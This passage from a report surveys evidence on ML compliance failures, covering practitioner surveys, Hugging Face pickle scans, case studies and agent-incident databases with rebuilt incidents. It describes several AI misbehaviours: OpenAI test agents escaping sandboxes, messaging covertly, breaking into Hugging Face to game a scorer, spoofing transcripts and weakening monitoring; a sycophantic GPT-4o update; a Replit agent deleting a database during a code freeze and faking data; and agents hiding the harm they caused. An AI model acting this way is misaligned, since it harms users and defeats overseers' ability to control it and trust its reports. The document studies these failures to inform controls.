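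Drift tests on applications also cannot detect a change in how people repay. If interest rates rise, the same kinds of people may apply and more of them may default, but the lender learns this only months later. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) note in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that a model's performance can decline while processor and memory use look normal. Staff who monitor only those measures will miss the decline.

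An enforced validation gate blocks the release of any model that misses a required threshold or lacks verifiable provenance. Most organisations will still want an emergency override, which can require a second person's approval and a written reason, and expire after a day. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of such mechanisms and found many designs and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic production settings.

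### What practitioners report about validation

*Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent surveys on data checks, with answers from 185 practitioners in 24 EU countries. Half said they check data for accuracy and reliability, and 41% reported missing documentation as a problem. The most common motive for fixing data problems was the effect on model performance (68%). A defect that breaks a rule without making the model less accurate may therefore get less attention.

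Some of the other half may work in roles where colleagues do the checking, so they did not necessarily skip a required check. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 57%, which does not account for any bias from recruiting people through their own contacts and online groups. They avoided asking whether anyone had broken a rule, because they thought people might not answer honestly.

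Code gives some evidence that doesn't rely on people's accounts of their own work. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 GitHub projects that showed some concern for privacy, fairness, explainability or safety. The projects did not log measurements of these qualities, such as fairness scores. Public projects may keep worse records than a bank, but one of Wang and Groth's participants had a similar problem and could show an auditor only "what we tested last month".

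*Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) surveyed practitioners in 11 countries and found that they still struggle to monitor model performance although several tools exist for it, so more tools may not be enough. Most of the evidence on this subject is self-reported. In the studies that *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) reviewed, interviews were the most common method and surveys had the most participants.

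### Failures that nobody reported

Facebook learned of its video bug because users noticed that their videos were missing. No customer would notice if the lender's log lost its oldest entries every night. Researchers who ask people about past failures will therefore hear about failures that users noticed far more often than about those they didn't.

They also cover only those who agree to answer. The European authorities contacted 7,943 organisations and got 764 answers. Four of the authorities that contacted the most organisations had response rates between 0.6% and 14%, while the others doing voluntary fact-finding reached at least 60%. The EDPB says possible reasons for not replying include having no procedure for erasure requests and fearing that the authority might open an investigation. If those reasons applied, the organisations with the worst practices were among the least likely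 to reply. The nine authorities that ran formal investigations got answers from every organisation they contacted, but those that launched new investigations covered only three to nine organisations each.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much this could matter. If 20% of the organisations that answered had no procedure, but 60% of those that stayed silent had none either, the true share would be about 56%:

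0.096 × 20% + 0.904 × 60% ≈ 56%

Interviewees are even less likely to disclose deliberate failures. An engineer may admit that her team was late with its documentation, but a manager who deleted log entries has a strong reason to hide it. This is one reason why field studies report many mistakes and few attacks by insiders, and the lender should not treat them as evidence that its own staff are honest.

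### Scans of public model repositories

Researchers can scan public model files without anyone's cooperation. They mainly look for ordinary malicious code, which can run on the lender's computer as soon as somebody loads the model. Many models use pickle, a Python file format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading the file carries out those instructions, and an attacker can add instructions that run any program.

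Pickle remains popular despite the warnings. Monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to a count cited in *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

*DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 popular and recently created repositories on Hugging Face and found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of them. Hugging Face scans such files and shows users the results. Of the 8,859 files with valid results, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe".

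The 21 files are 0.24% of those with a result, but the share of malicious files is not the same figure, because a scanner can raise a false alarm and some of the files with a different label or no label may be malicious. Files with no result outnumbered those labelled "unsafe" by more than 30 to one. The sample also consists of popular repositories, while Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models by April 2026 and an attacker's upload may have few downloads. A third of the scanned files were labelled "caution", which does little to help the lender's engineers decide what to do, and they may learn to ignore the label.

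Scanners can miss malicious code if they read a file differently from the program that loads it. *PickleFuzzer* searches for such differences between versions of the pickle software. A repository can also contain separate Python files that run when somebody loads the model, and a scan of the pickle file alone will miss them. A scanner that looks for dangerous instructions will not find a backdoor in the weights, because the weights are just ordinary numbers.

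A "safe" label also doesn't show who made the file. A digital signature would help show this, but *DITTO* counts files by scan result, not by whether the publisher signed them, so it gives no figure for signed models. The lender can avoid the pickle problem by accepting only formats that store numbers without instructions, such as safetensors. If it needs a model that exists only as a pickle file, it can convert the file on an isolated computer, but any backdoor in the weights will survive the conversion.

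## Case reports from regulators, companies and investigators

A case report traces a single failure from its cause to its outcome, whereas surveys and scans count failures. Regulators publish case reports when they take a company to court, and companies publish them after a public failure. Outside investigators can usually write one only if the company lets them see its records. It therefore matters who wrote each report and what they had to gain or lose.

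### Amazon's Alexa recordings

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, saves each request as a sound recording and a written transcript. Under US rules on children's online privacy, a company may keep data about a child under 13 only as long as is reasonably necessary for the purpose of collecting it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Amazon of breaking this rule and of ignoring users' requests to delete their data. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) describes failures involving recordings, transcripts and location data. These failures seem to have had different causes.

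Amazon chose to keep the recordings forever by default, including those of more than 800,000 children with their own profiles. It said it kept the children's recordings to answer their requests, let parents review old recordings and improve speech recognition. The FTC replied that answering a request takes a few seconds and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping every recording forever. In September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information, Amazon let users choose automatic deletion after three or 18 months, but it left the default unchanged.

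The transcripts are harder to classify. Until mid-2019, if a parent deleted a recording, Amazon deleted only the audio and kept using the transcript to improve its products. The transcript disappeared from the parent's screen, so the parent had no reason to suspect that Amazon still had a copy. The FTC calls this Amazon's practice, which suggests that Amazon chose to do it, but a deletion job written only for audio files would have had the same result.

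The location data look most like an accident. Amazon kept copies in secondary storage that users' deletion requests did not reach. It discovered the problem in February 2018, marked it as corrected in October, and learned six months later, in April 2019, that the correction had not worked. It took action again that September, then found further deletion errors on five occasions up to early 2022. The missing control was a deletion test after the repair, like the lender's search for its invented applicant. Amazon's employees regularly used the data in these stores to improve Alexa, so the company benefited from the error and may have felt less urgency to fix it.

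Amazon settled, agreeing to a $25 million civil penalty and a court order. The order also requires Amazon to delete child profiles unused for 18 months unless a parent asks to keep them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The FTC added that Amazon may not create or improve any data product with data that users have asked it to delete. These restrictions probably matter more to Amazon than the penalty, since its annual revenue is above $380 billion and it takes in $25 million in about 35 minutes.

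In response, Amazon pointed to its parental consent checks and its tools for deleting recordings and transcripts. The parties settled, so no court tested the FTC's account at trial. The dates of the location errors are still fairly strong evidence, since the FTC says Amazon itself discovered the errors.

A newer retention case shows that keeping old records can make a security breach worse. Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FTC ordered an education technology company to delete unnecessary data and limit how long it keeps the rest, after a breach exposed the personal information of more than 10.1 million students. Mondaq identifies the company as Illuminate Education, which had promised schools in its contracts that its security was reasonable. The case was not about machine learning, but the same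 reasoning applies to old training data, because nobody can steal records that a company has already deleted.

### Missing entries in Microsoft's audit logs

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions about an organisation's files. The organisation's audit log should record each time it uses a file. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that some of these entries were missing. He found the flaw by accident, while trying to create log entries to test a product his company was developing.

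The cause was a software flaw, and there is no sign that anyone at Microsoft intended it. The flaw could leave gaps in the log by accident, but Korman found that a user could also create them deliberately by asking Copilot in the right way. A dishonest employee could therefore have read confidential files without being logged before leaving the company.

Korman found the flaw on 4 July, according to Cybersecurity News' *Copilot Vulnerability Breaks Audit Logs*, and Microsoft fixed it on 17 August. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had found it and reported it to Microsoft a year earlier. Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* quotes Korman as saying that Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but decided not to notify customers. Customers who did not know about the flaw had no reason to look for other records of what their staff had read.

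The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, notes that nobody has described a specific harm. This is weak reassurance, because the log that would have revealed a theft is missing entries.

A simple test could have caught the flaw. A customer could ask Copilot about 100 known files, in varied wording, and check that the log gained 100 entries. If the log randomly missed 5% of uses, the probability of seeing at least one gap would be:

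1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

The customer would need to repeat the test after every update, because logging can fail again after it is fixed, as happened with a second Microsoft product. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, failed to log four kinds of administrative event between at least 29 August and 25 September 2025. These events concerned the sharing, authentication, logging and publication of agents, so somebody could have changed an agent's logging settings without leaving a record. Datadog reported the gap on 2 September, and Microsoft fixed it by 5 October. Logging of two of the four events then became inconsistent again, and was still unreliable in March 2026.

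Both accounts come from security companies that gain from publicity about such flaws. That is a reason to be careful about words like "critical", but others can repeat the tests, and Microsoft changed its software in response to both reports.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

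OpenAI wrote that the update's evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release. It later acknowledged that it had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' unease, despite the good results, and it chose to release it.

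The user trial was very unlikely to reveal this fault because people tend to like flattery, so a more sycophantic model might score higher than a better one. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday as a temporary fix and then withdrew the update. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and add more safeguards for honesty, which it listed among the principles of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The update was a compliance failure under those principles but not under OpenAI's testing requirements at the time, because nobody had skipped a required test. The managers deliberately released the update, but nobody seems to have wanted the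 result.

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent warnings that it had ignored. It is still hard to say how much weight the warnings deserved, because testers may often find a new model slightly off, and most of those models may turn out fine. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how many earlier updates had prompted similar remarks.

### OkCupid's photos and the models trained on them

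In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, access to nearly three million of its users' photos, along with location and other data. The FTC alleged that OkCupid placed no formal or contractual limits on how Clarifai could use them. Clarifai trained models on the photos. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, the transfer breached OkCupid's privacy policy and its users did not know about it.

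The FTC also alleged that OkCupid and its owner, Match, had concealed the transfer since September 2014, partly by trying to obstruct the FTC's investigation. When a news story revealed that the company had the data, OkCupid told reporters and users that it was not involved with that company. If the allegations are right, the audited party was the adversary, as with the lender's manager who edits the decision log. However, the FTC described denial and obstruction rather than the forging of a log or test report.

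The March 2026 settlement imposed no financial penalty, but it permanently bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting what data they collect and share. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and confirmed that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Deleting whole models avoids the difficulty of removing individual people's data from them, but the deletion came almost 12 years after the transfer. The certificate is Clarifai's own statement and cannot rule out a forgotten copy.

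### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the public site for sharing models. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with restricted internet access. The agents could install software packages from Artifactory, a store that OpenAI ran, and they found ways to use it to message each other and reach the internet.

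The two main accounts both date from August 2026. OpenAI wrote one, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of these three researchers are from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one is from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI's timeline shows how many chances its staff had to intervene.

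| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Left notes for each other in Artifactory, then reached the internet through a flaw in it | An internal team saw some of the messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory | Responders traced an alert to the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
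| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Found the compromise, took Artifactory offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Built a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Did not know about the attack |
| 16–17 July | — | Read Hugging Face's announcement and asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data were affected |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Investigated an alert and linked it to Hugging Face a day later |

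Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server process to having administrator access across several of the company's computing clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories and ran commands on 41 of the workers that process data sets for the site.

The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked through the specified weakness, so many agents had an impossible task. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. A generated flag would have been enough to pass, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer did check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents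 attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it.

This case falls between an accident and an attack. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, and OpenAI calls the attack an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the tests. Yet the agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and they joined because they thought it would help the other agents. The word "accident" describes the staff's decisions reasonably well, but controls against mistakes would have been too weak for these agents, as they were for the lender's release agent. A threat model would need two linked entries, one for staff who resumed testing before they understood the message board and one for agents that knowingly broke the rules of the test.

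### How far the evidence on the break-in can be trusted

Some of the agents learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. One agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. This is a minimum, since a careful substitution would be harder to find. All the substitutions they found were small and obvious tests, and the reasoning they saw was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

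Other records were incomplete because restarting a sandbox erased the log of the agent's recent activity. The investigators estimate that they had records of a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the system that stored them. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but they could not rule it out.

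OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. The seven questions it agreed to in advance did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company had responded. It could redact non-public information and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The three investigators spent six days on its premises. They could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts that were too long for people. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and the investigators noticed that it tended to describe the attacking agents' behaviour too charitably.

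Parts of the story nevertheless have independent support. Hugging Face detected and announced the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. By the time OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials and found OpenAI's Artifactory address in its own investigation. The attack and its route are therefore well established, but OpenAI is the only source for why staff let the test continue in June. That decision is probably the most useful part of the case for anyone designing controls.

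OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, removed Artifactory from the research environment and, on 25 July, halted all training and use of the main model. In October 2026 it disclosed that agents had also weakened its monitoring in other cases.

### Has anyone poisoned a production model?

None of these cases involves confirmed poisoning of the training data behind a model in commercial use. In the Hugging Face incident, an agent poisoned the software supply chain rather than a model's training data. It made Artifactory store the agent's program under the name of a trusted one, so any computer that requested the trusted program could have received the agent's version. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any computer ran the agent's program.

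Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay is a better-known possible case of adversarial failure, though experts classify it in different ways. The shortage of confirmed cases is also hard to interpret, because a successful attack could easily leave no case report. A well-made backdoor passes ordinary tests, and the attacker may use it only a few times.

Training can also go wrong without deliberate poisoning. The research agents that built the July message board had trained during the weeks when the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. They may have learned from that training that breaking the isolation rules was useful. Nobody has established this, and OpenAI's limits on the investigation kept Wijk and colleagues from examining it.

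### Warnings that did not stop the failure

The table compares the six cases that have enough detail on each point. The entries for missing controls are judgements about what would most probably have shortened each failure.

| Case | Requirement | Cause, actor and intent | How it came to light | How long it lasted | Missing control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Limits on keeping children's data; deletion requests | Amazon chose the default; the location errors look unintended | Amazon found the location errors; the FTC made them public | Location errors: 2018 to early 2022 | A deletion test after each repair | $25 million penalty and a court order |
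| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A complete audit log | Software flaw; no known intent | Outside developer, by chance | At least a year | A regular test of the log against known events | Fixed; customers not notified |
| Copilot Studio | A complete audit log | Software flaw; no known intent | Outside security researchers | From August 2025; partly unresolved in March 2026 | The same test, repeated after the repair | Partly fixed |
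| GPT-4o | OpenAI's principles for its models | Managers released it knowingly; the effect was unintended | The model's behaviour after release | Days | A required test for sycophancy | Update withdrawn |
| OkCupid | Its own privacy policy | Deliberate sharing by the company; alleged concealment | News story | 2014 to 2026 | Contractual limits on use | Settlement without a fine; photos and models deleted |
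| Hugging Face | Isolation rules; Hugging Face's control over access | Agents broke the rules knowingly; no person intended it | Hugging Face's detection, then an OpenAI alert | Six days, with earlier signs from May | A rule that stops a test after an escape | Tests stopped; main model locked away |

In four of the six cases, the company received a warning well before the failure ended. Amazon knew about its location data in 2018, Microsoft had Bargury's report a year before Korman's, OpenAI's testers disliked the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI's responders had seen the message board in June. A rule about what must happen after a warning would have helped more in these cases than better detection. For our lender, the rule might require that a failed deletion test stay open until a second person repeats it and finds nothing.

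### What a single case can establish

One confirmed case refutes the claim that something cannot happen. Before July 2026, a reviewer might have dismissed the idea that hundreds of test agents would cooperate to break into another company. A case can also reveal a mechanism that no survey would uncover, such as a mistaken belief that a check existed.

A case report cannot show how often a type of failure happens. The Hugging Face incident, for example, does not show what share of agent tests end in a break-in. Tens of thousands of agents started the ExploitGym tests and about 1,200 used the message board, but those figures describe one company's models on one benchmark full of impossible tasks. They would be a poor guide to the behavior of an agent that reads bank statements.

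A case also does not prove that the missing control would have worked. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June, the July attack would not have happened as it did, but the agents' habits would have remained and might have surfaced in another test. Cases are probably most useful as exercises. For example, the lender can take the case of Amazon's location data, ask which of its own data stores a deletion request would miss, and then run a test request to check.

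### How publicity and lawsuits select the cases

A case becomes public only if somebody notices it and somebody then publishes it:

known cases = actual cases × share noticed × share of those published

Public case reports can make a rare problem look as common as a frequent one, because companies notice and publish some kinds of failure more often than others. Suppose that companies make 1,000 retention mistakes in a year, notice 5% of them and publish a tenth of those, while they suffer ten break-ins, notice 80% and publish half of those. The public would learn of five retention mistakes and four break-ins, although the mistakes were a hundred times as frequent. These numbers are invented, but a forgotten copy of data is plainly easier to overlook than an intruder.

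Lawsuits tend to target large consumer companies that have made public promises. A complaint like the one against Amazon gives dates and internal discoveries that a company would seldom volunteer. Regulators who persuade companies to change may leave a less detailed record. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that ten leading AI developers changed their data protection practices, or committed to do so, after the British regulator intervened. If more regulators work this way, practices may improve while the number of detailed case reports falls.

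Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that an FTC commissioner described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". If the FTC ordered deletion less often, there would be fewer public examples of what happens to a model when its training data turn out to be unlawful.

An outside victim makes a large difference to whether an incident becomes public. On 26 May 2026, in a test unrelated to the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used six exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI described this in August, as background to the July break-in. It might never have become public if Hugging Face had not announced that break-in.

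Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware, while drafting the report and agreeing on redactions, that harsh findings could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their conclusions, but every investigator who depends on an invitation faces the same concern. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and submit the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. Such a log would include incidents without an outside victim, provided the companies did not choose which ones to enter.

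## Incident counts, surveys and rebuilt incidents

No full log of incidents exists, and creating one would need the companies' cooperation. Counts of failures therefore rely mostly on public reports, and their results depend on what the counter accepts as an incident. The share of cases with no attacker was 86% in one count of harm involving AI agents and 47% in another.

### Attacks and accidents among AI agents

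The higher figure comes from *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which describes a project called ROGUE-AI. The researchers collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They checked each report against the most detailed source they could find, corrected 76 records and found two that the sources contradicted. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and found that human error was the cause.

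Of the 199 incidents that met all their rules, 72 caused harm in the wild, and 62 of those had no attacker. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products, and 88 of those involved an adversary. Someone who read only the demonstrations would think almost every failure needs an attacker.

The two groups also differ in the kind of harm. Data loss was the most common harm in the wild, occurring in 32 of the 72 incidents, while only ten disclosed data. Among the demonstrated attacks, 44 of 89 disclosed data. People usually notice when their files disappear but may never notice that someone has copied them, so the count of incidents in the wild probably overrepresents accidents.

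Wang and colleagues excluded failures in a vendor's own infrastructure from their 199 incidents, so the missing entries in Microsoft's audit logs would probably not qualify. They also excluded agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, and any incident that nobody could reproduce without training a model. The last rule excludes poisoned training data and most backdoors, so the 199 incidents cannot show how common those attacks are. Ten attack campaigns described in threat reports form a separate group. If all ten counted as harm in the wild, the share without an attacker would fall from 86% to 76%.

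AI models did most of the labelling. Two models from different companies labelled each incident independently, and a third settled the 134 incidents on which they disagreed. The first two agreed closely on whether there was an attacker, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The third model later relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the earlier labels, and agreed with them on whether there was an attacker in 66. Even if all six mismatches were attacks mislabelled as accidents, 56 of the 72 incidents (78%) would still have had no attacker.

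The lower figure comes from *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 records from 2022 to 2026. Of its 184 cases of real harm, 92 were attacks in the wild, 87 were failures without an adversary, and five came from security disclosures and research demonstrations.

The registry's broader scope may explain much of the gap. It includes cases where the AI system was the target and did nothing harmful itself, cases where a person acted on the system's output, and cases involving robots and self-driving vehicles.

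Kumar and colleagues warn that none of these shares is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. The records also depend heavily on who publishes. A single website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in their main analysis, and excluding those 75 raised the share with real harm from 24% to 31%.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an AI coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

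The accounts emphasise different causes. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes a tool that ignored explicit instructions and then invented data to hide the error, which suggests that Replit needed a more obedient agent. Wang and colleagues focus on a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site, which suggests that Replit needed separate databases for the two.

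To test the second account, the researchers rebuilt the incident offline. In their version, a user reports that the search for executives in a demonstration program is broken. The agent's instructions declare a code freeze. The program's tests use the live database and recreate its table of executives each time they run, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes 1,206 records. The researchers also built a matched control, identical except that the tests use a temporary database.

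The effect of the shared database is the difference in how often harm occurs:

τ(M) = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here M is the model that runs the agent, h is the harm, and H is the hazard named in the report as the cause. do(H) means that the experimenters introduced the hazard themselves, and do(¬H) means that they removed it. Intervening matters because companies with shared databases may also be careless in other ways, so comparing them with other companies could mislead.

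Across all the rebuilt incidents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it. Its average effect is therefore:

17.9% − 0.2% ≈ 17.7 percentage points

Several checks help keep the comparison fair. A scripted reckless agent must cause the harm when the hazard is present and be unable to cause it in the control. Code compares the files, tools and instructions of the two versions. Code also examines the final state to determine whether harm occurred, because the agents' accounts are unreliable. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm.

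In the Replit test, the five models wiped the records in about half of the sessions but in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the shared database as a cause. Obedience also mattered. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the records in 60 further sessions, and two commercial coding products, which ran other models, stopped to ask for permission because of the freeze. Either a separate database or a more cautious agent could have prevented this version of the deletion, but only the separate database would work regardless of which model Replit used.

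An easier method is to ask a model what would have happened. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 judge whether workplace incidents would still have occurred if the AI system had had a different trait, such as being practical instead of imaginative. They attribute 83% of the incidents to systems whose traits did not match what workers wanted. This suggests ordinary design choices matter, but the evidence is a model's judgments about news reports, whereas rebuilt incidents test what happens when someone removes the blamed cause.

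### Results from 108 rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues built 108 such tests from 96 incidents. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, and in at most 1% of control sessions.

The paper also reports that the project reproduced the harm in 89% of the tests, but this figure includes later attempts. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 tests, or 53%. Older or weaker models caused it in 23 more without any change to the test, and current models may no longer make those mistakes. Another 16 tests reproduced the harm after the researchers allowed more steps or corrected details of the set-up. The reports behind the remaining 12 may still be accurate, since most leave out what led the agent to the harmful step.

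A result for a single incident is less reliable than the average across incidents. When another AI model rebuilt 11 of the incidents without seeing the originals, the overall rate of harm was similar, but the two versions agreed in only six of the 11 cases on whether the incident repeated. Some incidents were too complicated to rebuild in full. For the Hugging Face break-in, the researchers reproduced only the first step, the agents' use of a message board.

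One of the paper's main findings is that agents caused more harm in tests without an attacker than in tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. This holds for all five models, but prompt injection is only one kind of attack.

| Model | No attacker | Prompt injection and similar | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 26% |
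| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 37% |

The tests without an attacker caused more harm than all attacks together for only two of the five models. Much of the difference comes from malicious components, which are tools or packages that the user installs and that were harmful from the start or changed after approval. They caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions. An agent that ignores instructions hidden in an applicant's email could therefore still do damage with a supplier's malicious tool.

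The percentages also don't measure how likely each kind of failure is in ordinary use. The researchers sorted incidents into 38 classes by setting and cause, and made sure every class had at least one test. A rare kind of incident can therefore affect the average far more than its frequency in practice would justify.

### Warnings that name the hazard

Each model then repeated the 7 to 11 tests in which it had most reliably caused harm, with one change at a time. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of harm among the five models.

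| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note after each tool's output | 83% to 98% |
| A note that gives the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| A note that gives the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |
| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |

In the Replit test, the effective note stated that the tests drop the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of 40 sessions with notes of this kind. The neutral note of the same length made little difference, so the content of the warning mattered, not just the interruption.

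Only someone who knows about a hazard can write a warning about it. The lender could attach a warning to a script that deletes the only copy of its decision log, but not to a shared database that everyone has forgotten. Some models also go ahead despite a warning. In a closer study of 208 harmful sessions, the researchers classified 42 as ones where the agent saw the hazard and acted anyway. Nearly all of these involved Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

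Controls outside the model were often more effective. No session caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm actions, or when software tracked where data came from. The simulated user approved only what the task required, but the lender can't expect a tired employee to be that careful. GPT-5.6-luna also finished only 7 of 27 tasks when confirmation was required.

Checks on the tools themselves, such as lists of permitted actions and spending limits, let harm through in 26 of 730 sessions. When the researchers changed the form of the harmful action to avoid the check, harm got through in 98 of 352. A check works better if it covers exactly what matters. When a tool's description changed after the user approved it, approval by name allowed harm in 15 of 16 sessions, while approval tied to a hash of the description allowed none in 16.

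### Two public databases and what they count

ROGUE-AI and the registry cover mainly AI agents. The two best-known public databases cover AI of every kind, including credit scorers.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Incident numbers up to 1828 in mid-November 2026 | About 19,660 incidents and hazards on 5 December 2026 |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system | Harm that AI led to, directly or indirectly; also hazards that could plausibly lead to harm |
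| Source | Submissions from the public, mostly news articles | Groups of news articles from a news service |
| Who decides | Human editors | AI models |
| Typical counting error | One entry can cover many cases | One case can fill several entries |
| Intent | Optional, often blank | No field |

The totals come from the AI Incident Database's home page and from the OECD. Both collections are growing quickly. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) recorded 148 new incidents in the AI Incident Database from May to July 2026, and the database's numbering advanced by another 210 by mid-November. The OECD monitor added about 700 entries in roughly the three weeks before 5 December.

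The OECD total is more than ten times as large partly because it includes hazards, which are events that have harmed nobody. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that hazards made up 5,312 of the OECD's 14,530 entries around May 2026. Recent entries in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* include a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, classed as a hazard, and job cuts at the airline Qantas, classed as an incident.

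Duplicates also add to the monitor's total. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later can become a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three separate cases after removing duplicates and general articles. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, the 12 matching entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two entries about whole platforms.

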